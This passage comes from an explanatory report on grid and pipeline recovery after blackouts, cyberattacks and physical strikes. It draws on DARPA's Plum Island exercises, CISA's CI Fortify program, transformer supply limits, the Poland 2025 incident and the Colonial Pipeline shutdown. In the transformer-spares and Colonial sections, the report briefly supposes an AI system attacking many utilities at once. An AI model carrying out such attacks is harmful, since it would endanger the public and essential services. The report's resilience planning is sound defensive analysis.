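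Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the winter storm cost Texas $80 billion to $130 billion, including indirect losses. The US weather agency NOAA put the storm's cost at about $24 billion, even though its figure covers other states too. Much of the gap probably comes from which losses each figure includes. Both include burst pipes and other storm damage, so neither gives the cost of losing electricity alone. The figures for Spain and for 2003 are better evidence of what a blackout alone costs.

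### Advantages the operators had

Most of the equipment survived in all three events. Protective relays disconnected generators and lines before the disturbance could wreck them, as INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, describes in its account of the 2025 collapse. Spain had all 680 of its transmission substations back in service by the next morning because it did not have to rebuild them. The cold in Texas damaged more equipment, but much of what froze worked again once it thawed.

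The operators could also mostly trust their instruments. In 2003, though, a software fault silenced the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realize that their lines were failing. Frozen sensors at some Texas plants gave false readings, and operators in Spain had no readings from many small solar installations. These faults were accidents rather than attempts to mislead the people doing the repairs. Once operators knew about a fault, they could check with a neighboring control room or send someone to look.

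No one was working against the repair, either. When a black start failed in Galicia, the operators could bring in power from the next zone and expect the line to stay on. An attacker still inside the control system could have switched the line off again.

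## Restarting a grid when its controls cannot be trusted

If a cyberattack had caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the operators might have had no SCADA, or a SCADA system that showed false readings and still obeyed an intruder's commands. No utility is known to have restarted a large grid in either condition, so the evidence comes from companies' own plans and exercises on a small test grid.

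### What eight grid operators expected

The 2015 attack in Ukraine prompted staff at the US regulators FERC and NERC to ask eight American grid operators how they would carry out their restoration plans if they lost SCADA during a widespread blackout. In the resulting study, published in 2017, all eight said they could still restore power, though it would take longer. The study gives no figure for the extra time.

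Much of a black start is done by staff inside power stations, who don't need SCADA. The operators said that their self-starting generators and the next power stations on each cranking path could start without it. Plant staff can hold an island's frequency steady from the generator's own controls and report it to the control room by phone. If an attacker had tampered with those controls, the operators would use another generator or build outward from a different island.

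Most of the extra work is at the substations between the plants. For each step, the dispatcher has to phone a technician on site, who closes the breaker, reads the meters and reports the result. Operators also have to convert the readings with reference tables, because substation meters generally show current in amperes while control rooms use megawatts.

In the control room, staff keep track of the grid on paper. They mark printed diagrams in different colors to show which lines are live and which breakers are closed, and some companies assign "pinners" to do this with colored pins. One company has a "communicator" who organizes the readings that arrive from the field. Most of the operators also keep a spreadsheet of each island's generation and demand to work out how much more demand they can safely add.

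Reconnecting customers becomes especially laborious, because the dispatcher, the technician and the power station have to coordinate each block by voice. In the earlier example, an island reconnects 20 feeders one at a time, at ten minutes each. If phone calls add an assumed five minutes to each step, the job takes 300 minutes instead of 200.

All of this depends on people being able to communicate, which was a problem in Spain even without an attack. The eight operators had satellite phones or other backup wireless systems, and they expected ordinary cell networks to be overloaded. Some also worried that too many people would use satellite phones at once.

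The operators expected more difficulty in the later stages. As islands grow and join, control rooms rely on software that estimates conditions across the whole grid and checks what would happen if a line or generator failed. That software needs data from SCADA. One operator planned to use a model that engineers would update every few hours from field readings, but conditions on a recovering grid can change a lot between updates.

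Operators might also choose to keep the islands apart if they don't know whether the attacker still has access, because separation limits how much a second attack can black out. But each island then needs enough spare capacity to survive the loss of its own largest generator. If there are four islands and the largest generator in each produces 100 megawatts, they must keep 400 megawatts in reserve between them. A single combined grid might need only 100, and could use the other 300 to supply customers.

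### Crews and batteries

The operators would staff only some substations, starting with those on cranking paths. Some had also identified substations near large power stations or at points where islands join as priorities. When a technician finished switching at one site, some companies would send someone else to watch the meters there and move the technician to the next. The replacements might be line workers or construction staff who rarely read substation meters. After a drill, one company decided to give them regular refresher training.

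Most of the operators expected crews to work 12-hour shifts, or 16 hours at most in an emergency. On 12-hour shifts with no days off, 100 people could cover 50 substations around the clock, less than half the earlier figure of 210. But each person would work 84 hours a week. They might manage that for several days, but hardly for the two months or more that the Ukrainian companies went without full remote control.

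Many substations have a cot or two, but they generally lack enough food, water and toilets for a long stay, and the hotels where companies would put their crews may have no power. Most of the operators also expected heavy traffic to delay crews, and one had arranged for helicopters.

Batteries set a tighter limit. When a substation loses its outside supply, batteries run its relays, its communications and the mechanisms that move its breakers. At the eight companies, these batteries typically last at least eight hours. All eight companies thought full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day, and longer without SCADA. If it took 30 hours and power reached the substations at an even pace, only about 27 percent would have power again before an eight-hour battery ran down. The real share could be lower, because a black start is slowest at the beginning.

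Dead batteries can also stop a substation from sending readings to the control room, even if engineers have SCADA working again. Crews that arrive early can make the batteries last longer by switching off nonessential equipment. Some operators have installed permanent generators at every substation on their restoration paths, and several have portable ones. Those generators need fuel, and one operator warned that a priority contract with a supplier does not guarantee delivery. The depot may need electricity to pump fuel into its trucks or to open the garage doors.

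These findings come from the operators' own accounts. The study team read the companies' plans and visited all eight, but did not watch anyone restore a grid. Most of the companies had not included the loss of SCADA in their restoration drills. FERC had also sought companies it considered competent and experienced with blackouts or severe storms, so a typical utility may be less prepared. The study mainly assumed that SCADA was unavailable, and operators have a harder job if they receive false readings or are attacked again while they work.

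### The Plum Island exercises

In November 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested restarting a grid while an attacker was still active. The black-start exercise ran from November 1 to 7 on Plum Island, off the tip of Long Island in New York, and involved more than 100 people, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid*. It was part of a research program, launched with $77 million in federal funding, to develop tools for restarting a grid during a cyberattack. Grid operators from utilities worked with the researchers who had built the tools, while a "red team" playing the attackers tried to stop them.

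The tiny test grid had live 13.2-kilovolt lines on a part of the island cut off from the wider grid (Sobczak, 2018, *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*). Its substations sat in trailers and had 40 or 50 breakers between them, some compromised, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*.

Two mock utilities, A and B, each had their own control center. In the scenario, much of the country had been without power for a month and the backup batteries were empty. The energy secretary had ordered Utility B to keep one old brick building supplied no matter what happened. The organizers fitted the building with inflatable dancing figures, like the ones outside car dealerships, so that everyone could see whether it had power.

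Utility B first restored power to the building by hand, because it assumed it could not trust its computers. Utility A then built a cranking path, one substation at a time, to give the building a second power source. Defense One reports that the two utilities were supplying the building together by the sixth day. Then the red team knocked out Utility B and attacked Utility A. The same day, a data-wiping attack forced the participants to rebuild much of their network settings. They had restored power to the building by the end of the seventh day, although Utility B had been lost.

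As in Ukraine, operating the equipment by hand had restored power early on, but here the attackers were still active and cut it off again.

The researchers spent one of the seven days chasing what they thought was an attack but turned out to be an anomaly in how the grid was running. Walter Weiss, who led the program, said that people in that position were "going to get pretty paranoid". The same could easily happen at a real utility, since after several attacks any odd reading looks suspicious and someone has to rule out an intruder.

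More ordinary problems also caused delays. Some of the tools worked but needed adjusting by their inventors, who were based across the water and had to wait an hour or two for a ferry. Weiss thought the wait in a real attack could be days or more, because a few experts would have to travel between many sites. Rain also grounded a balloon meant to detect which lines were live.

Progress was slow partly because malware could return to a repaired device almost as soon as crews connected it to an infected one. The teams therefore checked each improvement before moving on, according to *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (T&D World, 2020) by Craig Miller, whose organization supplied one of the tools. A technician can protect a breaker by switching it to local control, since most breakers then ignore remote commands. But someone has to go back to the substation each time the breaker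 needs operating, which adds to the staffing problem.

The exercise lasted seven days because DARPA had planned it that way, so its length does not show how long a grid under attack takes to restart. The red team had about ten days' worth of attacks ready and made them harder whenever the defenders got ahead. Defense One concluded that the operators were almost bound to reach their goal by a narrow margin, because the organizers were trying to find the limits of the tools rather than time a recovery.

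The repair time in the exercise isn't a safe upper or lower limit for a real attack. The defenders had several teams of specialists for a few trailers, far more help than a real utility could expect at each substation. But the red team kept attacking during the repair, which the attackers in Ukraine mostly did not do. The exercise is much better evidence of what causes delays than of how long they last.

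DARPA ran the seventh and last exercise over five days in October 2020, with three utilities that had to supply one another. According to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), the main change was that volunteers from utilities and the National Guard, rather than researchers, ran the tools. Many participants joined remotely because of the pandemic.

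Both changes should ease the shortage of experts that worried Weiss in 2018. Utilities could use the tools without waiting for the people who invented them, and a specialist could help several sites in a day without traveling. But remote help needs a working communications link, which an attack may have cut. DARPA was also judging its own program, and its announcement gives no restoration time.

The program left other problems open. DARPA noted that grid devices have no built-in way to extract evidence of what an intruder has done to them, which slows eviction. It also said that utilities without SCADA have to spend weeks building models of grids with tens of thousands of points. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a prototype that could produce such a model within minutes on a laptop. DARPA's estimate of weeks may be too pessimistic for a well-prepared company, since several operators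 in the 2017 study planned to reuse models saved from earlier work. It seems more plausible for a grid so badly disrupted that the saved models no longer match it.

### Planning to run alone for months

On May 5, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify, a program to help critical infrastructure keep running during a conflict. It asks operators to prepare for a much longer emergency, with safe operation lasting "weeks to months while isolated", as CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* reports. Operators should assume that phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that intruders will have "some access to the OT network", according to CISA's program page, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes.

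A utility isolates itself by disconnecting its OT from office IT, suppliers and the internet while continuing to serve customers. So that operators can recover if isolation fails, CISA tells them to document their systems, keep backups, and practice replacing equipment or switching to manual operation. In a commentary for POWER, JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense highlights CISA's warning about licensing servers, which some systems may need to contact before they can run again. A utility that has cut itself off could therefore rebuild a system but be unable to start it.

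A utility that owns the radio and fiber links to its substations can cut every outside connection and still use SCADA. One that rents those links from a phone company may have to operate manually, with technicians and paper diagrams. Most of the operators in the 2017 study thought it was important to own their communications systems, partly for this kind of emergency.

Isolation stops an attacker from sending new commands from outside, but it does not remove malicious code already in the controllers, which may keep running or start later. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), an earlier program with the same name, accounts for this. It calls for operators to be able to rebuild their isolated systems completely, using tested offline backups and spare equipment stored where crews can reach it quickly.

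The Australian program sets a target of three months in isolation. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, agency official Heidi Hutchison said a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so the longer target makes companies plan properly for the loss. Such a plan would also leave a company better placed if the crisis lasted six months.

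In July 2026 the Australian and American agencies published joint advice on how to isolate vital systems. CISA (2026) says that physical disconnection is the best option and recommends doing it in stages, with regular tests. In its example, an electricity transmission company first cuts off remote workers and isolates its OT completely only at the fifth stage. The plan can fail because of hidden connections, since office and control systems may share data storage, a directory of user accounts or the service that sets their clocks. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would probably have to spend money on changes, and her agency cannot force them to.

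CISA has not said how many operators could already do all this. On September 21, 2026, an official said the agency and its allies were still assessing operators' ability to isolate and recover, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. They plan to turn the results into guidance on recovery. Matthew Rogers, a control systems expert at CISA, warned that short tests of separate parts can look successful, but that operators won't know whether a plan works until they test the whole system.

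The limited evidence suggests that many operators would struggle to isolate their systems. The Australian Signals Directorate said that operators might have trouble isolating them completely at first. Castellanos writes in POWER that most utilities think they are more isolated than they are, though he works for a security company, which has an interest in pointing out the gap.

CISA may also find it hard to check many more companies. In May its acting director, Nick Andersen, expected the number of assessments to increase considerably as the agency hired staff. But by September CISA was ending six other free cybersecurity assessments, and the head of an industry group blamed "severe budget cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). It is unclear whether the cuts affect CI Fortify. For now, an estimate of recovery time should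 not assume that a typical utility could run in isolation for months.

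## Replacing damaged transformers and controllers

Hand switching and black starts work only if the equipment survives. When it doesn't, recovery must wait for repairs or replacements, which can take hours for a small controller with a good backup and years for a large power transformer. Missiles and drones have destroyed grid equipment on a large scale, but computer attacks have not done so yet.

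### Why a large transformer is slow to replace

Power stations use large transformers to raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines, and substations use them to lower it near customers. High-voltage units make up less than 3 percent of the transformers in US substations but carry at least 60 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015).

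Most large transformers are custom-made for one site. Engineers may spend three or four months on the design. Workers then wind copper wire by hand around a core of special steel, stopping often for engineers to check the work. The finished transformer must pass extensive tests. A factory generally builds large transformers on a single production line, so each order waits for the ones ahead of it.

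Finished transformers are difficult to move. One 345-kilovolt transformer described by the Congressional Research Service weighs 435 tons, including 29,000 gallons of cooling oil. Units like this usually travel on special railcars with up to 36 axles, and in 2015 the United States had fewer than 20 railcars that could carry 500 tons or more. Some older substations no longer have a rail connection. Trucks carry less and need special permits, police escorts and a route without low bridges or narrow tunnels.

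Few factories can build the largest transformers. In 2015, manufacturers said five American plants could make units of 345 kilovolts or above, though it was unclear how many those plants had produced. New capacity takes years to add. A Hitachi Energy executive quoted in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) said that factory machinery can take two to four years to arrive. Manufacturers also have to train engineers in custom design and secure enough of the grain-oriented electrical steel used in the cores.

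### Lead times and prices in 2025 and 2026

In 2010 an American utility could expect to wait 5 to 16 months for a high-voltage transformer. Average lead times for power transformers rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power Magazine reports that the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025 found an average of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid.

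Some buyers wait much longer than the average. Analysts at the consultancy PwC estimate that high-capacity units take up to four years to arrive (ESS News, *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*, 2026). One American factory had already quoted five years by 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. The main cause is demand. Orders for substation power transformers have more than doubled since 2019, and Power Magazine cites an estimated 30 percent supply shortfall for 2025.

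These figures are for normal orders, which spend much of the lead time in a queue. If a transformer still takes 5 to 16 months to design, build and deliver, a 29-month lead time includes 13 to 24 months of queueing. A factory could avoid most of that wait for an emergency order by building it before other customers' orders. But it could do this for only a few units before emergency orders had to wait for each other.

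One recent replacement was much faster than average. Lightning destroyed a 230-kilovolt transformer in Maricopa, Arizona, on August 7, 2024, and the substation was back in service nine months later, according to Transformer Technology's *Fire-Damaged Arizona Substation Restored After 9-Month Repair* (2025). This suggests how quickly a transformer can be replaced when only one substation needs one, but a single case can't establish a typical emergency lead time, and higher-voltage transformers may take longer.

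Governments could help by deciding which customers' orders manufacturers fill first. The US Defense Production Act lets federal agencies require companies to fill defense-related orders before others. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the president determined in April 2026 that grid supply chains are essential to national defense. That determination alone does not give any utility's order priority, and the US government cannot compel the foreign factories that supply many American utilities to fill their orders first.

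Utilities told GAO, Congress's audit office, that a large power transformer can cost up to $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands of dollars to move (*DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves*, 2023). Power Magazine reports that transformer prices have risen 77 percent since 2019, while the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* gives an increase of roughly 40 percent from 2020 to 2024, after inflation. The two estimates are close if the 77 percent is not adjusted for inflation, because general US prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025. The Department of Energy has said that "some transformers" cost four to nine times as much as they did five years earlier, but this doesn't show how much the average price has risen.

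### The Metcalf shooting

Early on April 16, 2013, gunfire hit the Metcalf substation, which supplies power to California's Silicon Valley. In the best-known account, from *The Wall Street Journal* as quoted by KPBS (2014), the shooting knocked out 17 transformers and repairs took 27 days.

The state regulator's count is different. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013) lists ten single-phase transformers and three transformer banks with gunshot damage, and six damaged circuit breakers. A bank can contain several transformers, often one for each of the three phases of the current. The two counts agree if the shots hit seven transformers in the three banks, but the regulator did not give a total.

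No customer lost power. Grid operators rerouted electricity around the substation and asked power plants in Silicon Valley to produce more. Repairing the equipment took almost four weeks.

The repairs were quick because the transformers could be saved. PG&E, the utility that owns the substation, switched them off to prevent further damage. In *Metcalf Substation* (2013), a message from that month, PG&E said that the units had not failed massively and should return to service in four to five weeks. The regulator put the damage, including the breakers, at $15.4 million. That is about $900,000 for each of the 17 transformers, or roughly a tenth of the price of a large new unit.

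Metcalf is therefore good evidence of how long it takes to repair damaged transformers on site, but it provides little evidence about replacing them. If the 17 units had burned out, PG&E would have needed spares or new transformers, and the job could have taken years.

### Ukraine's repairs under fire

Ukraine has had to replace transformers on a scale no other country has faced in recent decades. Russia began a campaign of missile and drone strikes on the country's power system on October 10, 2022. By April 2023 the strikes had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory, according to the UN Development Programme. The International Energy Agency estimated that strikes in 2022 and 2023 damaged about half of Ukraine's large substations.

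Even so, service often returned quickly. On November 23, 2022, strikes disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear plants and blacked out most of the country. Two days later the grid company, Ukrenergo, was meeting about 70 percent of demand. In April 2023, about a month after the last of that winter's large attacks, Ukraine had enough electricity to resume exports.

In six months, crews had patched some of the 42 transformers and routed power around others, rather than replacing them all. Demand had also fallen because the war had closed factories and driven millions of people abroad, and the weather was getting warmer. Ukraine's experience shows how well a damaged grid can meet lower demand, which is different from full recovery.

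Ukrenergo drew on its own stocks and then on donations, but many foreign transformers did not fit because much of Ukraine's high-voltage grid runs at 330 or 750 kilovolts, which few countries in the European Union use. Lithuania, which has a 330-kilovolt grid, sent a used transformer weighing nearly 200 tonnes in early 2023, by sea to Romania and then overland. It later donated an entire retired power station for parts. Moving the station's 2,399 tonnes of equipment took 149 shipments over 11 months, according to the European Commission. Crews also salvaged parts from wrecked equipment and protected surviving transformers with sandbags, wire cages full of stone and, at some sites, concrete shelters.

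Strikes in the spring of 2024 knocked out about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, and a power station that has lost its turbines or boilers is harder to work around than a damaged substation. The World Bank and its partners put the damage to Ukraine's energy sector at $20.5 billion by the end of 2024. In their next assessment, they found that the amount of damaged or destroyed energy equipment grew by roughly a fifth in 2025. These totals also cover heating, fuel and other parts of the energy sector, so they overstate the damage to the grid alone.

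Russia has repeatedly struck places that crews had only just repaired. On January 9, 2026, an attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heat, about half the city's total. Crews had reconnected most of them by January 20, when another attack cut off 5,635. Vitali Klitschko, the mayor, said that nearly 80 percent of those, or about 4,500 buildings, had only recently had their heat restored.

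A second strike can also destroy a replacement that took months to arrive, leaving no spare for the next repair. Repair crews are at risk too, and by late 2025 the energy ministry had counted about 160 energy workers killed since the invasion. A utility may therefore hold back a scarce transformer until it can protect the site.

### What broke in Poland

On December 29, 2025, attackers struck the computers of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Dragos, which was helping with the response, found that the attackers had "disabled key equipment beyond repair", The Record reported, though Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Poland had thwarted the attack and that the power system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*.

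The two statements are compatible because Tusk was talking about the power system and Dragos about individual devices. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, supports Tusk on electricity supply. The farms kept generating throughout the attack, and the team found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heat plant, security software blocked the attempt to erase data.

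CERT Polska also confirms that the attackers damaged controllers at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or operate those sites remotely. In two cases protective relays shut down and would not restart. The attackers also made other communications devices unreachable, apparently to slow the repair.

It is harder to say how much of this damage was permanent. CERT Polska describes corrupted and deleted software, which a manufacturer can sometimes reload, and its account of the farms does not say how many devices owners had to replace. Dragos's claim of damage "beyond repair" is plausible for some of the electronics, especially since the Ukrainian companies had to replace corrupted converters in 2015. But neither organization reported damage to a large transformer, and replacing a controller is a much smaller job than replacing one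 of those.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from that day, at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. This attack did stop machinery, shutting down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system at about 7 a.m. Operators began repairs about half an hour later, resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

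The quick repair had two drawbacks. Maintenance was under way at the plant, so the staff first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and they began the repair while the attackers were still in the network. The attackers stayed until about 10:10 a.m., and more persistent ones might have stopped the turbine again. Resetting the controllers also erased records of what had happened, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. One controller never started again, and a laboratory could not recover any data from it.

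Restarting machines quickly can delay removing the attacker, because it can destroy evidence of what the attacker did. A plant with several identical controllers could keep one untouched as evidence and install a spare in its place. The plant would need to have the spare on site already, with a tested copy of the controller's program.

### Whether computer commands can destroy machinery

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in March 2007 that computer commands alone can wreck a large machine. In the Aurora test, a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator shook violently, threw off parts and filled with smoke before it stopped, damaged beyond use.

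Attackers have since caused physical damage outside the laboratory. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, probably ruined about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran. In 2014 the German government's information security office reported that attackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks.

It is much less certain that this could happen at many grid sites at once. Each of these cases involved a single site, and the researchers in the Aurora test had chosen the machine and controlled everything around it. Generators also differ from transformers, which have few moving parts. MeriTalk's *GAO Prods DoE to Action on Cyber Risky Grid Transformers* quotes GAO's warning that "cyberattacks can damage transformers", but there is no publicly known case of a cyberattack destroying a large one.

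Damaging transformers through a cyberattack would probably be difficult. Transformers and their protection differ from site to site, so a method that worked at one substation might fail at the next. Many transformers also have mechanical safety devices that operate without a computer. The 2016 attack on Kyiv may have been meant to damage equipment, but it damaged none.

Widespread damage is still possible. Dragos points out that many small energy sites share the same configuration, which lets attackers repeat what worked elsewhere, and the attackers in Poland disabled similar controllers at multiple sites in one day. For now, estimates of recovery time can reasonably include widespread damage to controllers but should treat widespread loss of transformers as a separate, less likely scenario.

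### Spares, mobile units and rerouting

Rerouting power is the fastest remedy because it uses equipment already in place. Grid planners generally prepare for the loss of one high-voltage substation, as happened at Metcalf. If several fail in the same area, the remaining lines may be unable to carry the load, and operators would then have to ration power with rolling blackouts. Rerouting also leaves less spare capacity for the next failure.

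Utilities that share spares don't each need to buy a full set. Members of the US electricity industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program are bound by contract to supply transformers to one another. But the obligation applies only after a documented act of terrorism and a presidential declaration of emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. An attack by an AI system with no clear human perpetrator might not obviously count as terrorism. Members could still share voluntarily, but lawyers and regulators might then need time to approve each transfer.

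Smaller utilities have less protection. The Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* argues that existing programs mostly serve large utilities and leave out many electric cooperatives and public power companies. The council may be biased because it is campaigning for a government reserve, but GAO also found that cost stops some utilities from keeping spares.

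In 2024, NIAC proposed a "virtual reserve", in which the government would promise to buy transformers if orders fell below a set level, rather than store them. Manufacturers could then expand without fearing a drop in demand, according to Utility Dive. This might shorten lead times after several years, but it wouldn't help a utility that needed a transformer within a week. A physical reserve would help sooner, but the National Academies committee warned that it might lead utilities to buy fewer spares of their own, and recommended limiting a federal reserve to major disasters.

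Mobile transformers can greatly reduce transport and installation time. In a demonstration called RecX, the US Department of Homeland Security and its industrial partners moved three compact 345-kilovolt units from St. Louis to Houston and installed them in less than a week. The units cost $7.5 million each, and the design could replace about a quarter of the American transformers in its voltage class. The test began with finished transformers and a prepared site, so it did not measure manufacturing time. By May 2015 the manufacturer had no commercial orders.

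Standard designs would make spares more useful, because one unit could fit many substations. The National Academies committee favored research on transformers that could work at several voltages. These might be less efficient than custom units, which matters over decades of use, but a utility could use them temporarily. Sites that use the same controller model could also share a stock of spares, but this adds the risk that one attack disables the controllers at all of those sites.

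### A worked example

In 2007 one American grid region had 188 transformers rated at 500 kilovolts and 29 spares, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose that 20 of those spares fit where they are needed and that crews can install them all within three months. Suppose also that factories deliver one new transformer a month to the region, starting after 12 months if they put the region first or after 29 months if it has to join the normal queue.

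| Transformers lost | Still missing after using spares | Last replacement, emergency orders | Last replacement, normal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 30 | 10 | 21 months | 38 months |
| 60 | 40 | 51 months | 68 months |

Losing 30 transformers instead of 15 makes recovery seven times as long, even with emergency orders, because the region runs out of spares after replacing 20 and then depends on factories for the rest.

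If the region lost 60 transformers, it could cut the emergency time from 51 months to 31 either by doubling its usable spares from 20 to 40 or by doubling factory deliveries to two a month. The 20 extra spares would cost about $200 million at $10 million each, and the region can buy them before an attack. But a manufacturer that starts expanding after the attack might wait two to four years for machinery alone, and by then the region would have received many of its replacements anyway.

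Customers would not necessarily be without power for all of that time. After losing 60 transformers and installing 20 spares, the region would have 148 working units, or 79 percent of the original number. If 90 percent of the original number were enough to supply everyone, the region would need only 21 more, and the last of those would arrive after 32 months of emergency deliveries. Until then it would have to ration electricity when demand was high, though how much would depend on which transformers had failed. Losing a few that serve the same city could be worse than losing many spread across the region.

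The example is probably too optimistic for a national attack. Other regions would need the same spares, railcars and factory slots, so a region that could get 12 new transformers a year if it alone were attacked might get only two or three.

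## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021

On May 7, 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline. The company could not tell how far the intruders had gone, so as a precaution it shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The pipeline was undamaged, unlike the equipment in the earlier cases, which stopped because attackers switched it off or broke it. The main lines stayed off for five and a half days, and many filling stations were empty for longer.

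The system runs about 5,500 miles, including its branches, between Houston and New Jersey. It normally moves about 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day. The Southeast depends on it most, because no refineries between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic make much transportation fuel, according to *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021), a bulletin from the US Energy Information Administration.

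### The decision to stop

The attackers, a group called DarkSide, used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key. A control room supervisor ordered the shutdown that morning. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, defended the decision a month later at a Senate hearing, published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022). He said it was worth stopping the pipeline if there was even a "one percent chance" that the intruders had reached the OT. By the time of the hearing, investigators had found no evidence that the intruders had done so, but Blount said the company probably did not know this for days.

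Taken literally, a one percent chance was a weak reason to stop if only pumping time was at stake. In September 2016 a leak in Alabama closed one of Colonial's main lines, and crews were still working on it 12 days later, according to EIA's *Pipeline shutdown disrupts gasoline supply in the Southeast* (2016). A one percent chance of losing 12 days is an expected loss of about three hours, far less than the five and a half days lost in the 2021 shutdown. The shutdown makes more sense if the company feared something worse, such as a fatal fire, or thought the chance was well above one percent. The supervisor also could not have known that morning how long the pipeline would stay off.

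### Five and a half days of checks and workarounds

Colonial did not know at first whether someone had also physically attacked the pipeline, so it sent more than 50 employees to inspect it. They walked and drove about 5,000 miles of pipeline a day, and the company added air patrols. Blount said the ground inspections covered over 29,000 miles in total. The company kept the pipeline under pressure so that it could restart sooner, and staff monitored the pressure by reading gauges in the field.

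Blount decided to negotiate with the attackers on the first evening, before he knew how much of the network they had affected. The company paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, on May 8. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them, or 85 percent, but these were worth about $2.3 million because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

Colonial received a decryption tool in return for the ransom, but how well it worked is disputed. Senator Rob Portman cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had not really worked. Blount replied that it worked "to some degree" but was not perfect. Colonial also had good backups, though specialists needed days to go through them. Blount deferred to Mandiant, the security firm he had hired, on how much the tool had helped in those first days, so it isn't clear that the ransom shortened the shutdown.

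Meanwhile, crews ran parts of the system by hand. Some small branch lines were working by May 9, and a main line from Greensboro, North Carolina, to Maryland followed on May 10, according to Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*. That line could run only while fuel remained in nearby storage tanks, because the lines that normally refilled them were still off. By the afternoon of May 11, the company had delivered about 41 million gallons since the shutdown began, roughly a tenth of what the pipeline would usually have carried in that time.

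Managers considered running the whole system manually but decided that repairing the necessary office systems would be quicker. Blount told the Senate committee that many of the people who used to run the pipeline by hand had retired, and that those still at the company had made even the partial service possible.

Colonial restarted the pipeline at about 5 p.m. on May 12 and reported normal flow on May 17, ten days after the shutdown. It had concentrated first on the systems it needed to run the pipeline, which was a much smaller job than cleanly rebuilding its whole network. Colonial was still bringing back seven finance systems in the week of the hearing, a month after the attack, and Blount said restoring everything after such an attack takes many months.

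Two tasks therefore delayed the restart: gaining confidence that the pipeline was safe to run, and restoring the office systems it depended on. No published account breaks down the five and a half days between them. But the first task alone can keep undamaged equipment idle, and that time is part of the outage, just as repair time is.

Colonial had unusual help. It hired three security firms, the FBI investigated, and the Department of Energy gave it a single point of contact for the rest of the government. If an AI attack hit hundreds of companies at once, most would have to wait for specialists, and some would probably keep working equipment switched off in the meantime. Estimates of recovery time should include this delay, even where nothing is broken.

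### Why deliveries lagged behind the restart

Electricity reaches customers almost as soon as the last breaker closes, but fuel has to travel through the pipeline. The EIA puts its speed at about 5 miles per hour. OPIS, a fuel-price reporting service, puts it at 4 miles per hour in *Colonial Pipeline Shutdown Analysis* (2021) and says gasoline takes 18 to 21 days to travel from Texas to the far end.

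Even so, Colonial was delivering to all its markets within a day of restarting, though fuel could have moved only about 120 miles in that time. This was possible because a stopped pipeline stays full, so fuel comes out at the far end once the pumps run. But different fuels travel through the pipe in batches, one behind another, so the next batch to arrive may not be the fuel a city needs.

Suppose a city's next batch of gasoline was 600 miles away when the pipeline stopped. At 5 miles per hour, it would have arrived 120 hours later, on the morning of May 12, if the pipeline had kept running. Because the pipeline didn't restart until 5 p.m. that day, the gasoline would have arrived at 5 p.m. on May 17, or at 11 p.m. on May 18 if it moved at 4 miles per hour. Tanker trucks would then have had to carry it from the city's storage terminal to filling stations.

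The shutdown delayed this batch, like every other batch in the pipeline, by five and a half days. The fuel's slow speed affected when customers felt the delay but not how long it lasted. In this city, almost all of the delay came after the pipeline had restarted.

### Stopped flow and panic buying

Filling stations ran out of gasoline partly because the pipeline had stopped and partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Deliveries usually replenish gasoline stocks along the route every five to six days, according to the US government's *National Critical Functions Assessment* (2021), issued during the shutdown. To separate the effect of the stoppage from that of the rush, suppose a terminal gets a delivery every five and a half days and holds enough gasoline for eight days after each one. The shutdown doubles the gap between deliveries to 11 days, so the terminal is empty for three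 days even if everyone buys as usual.

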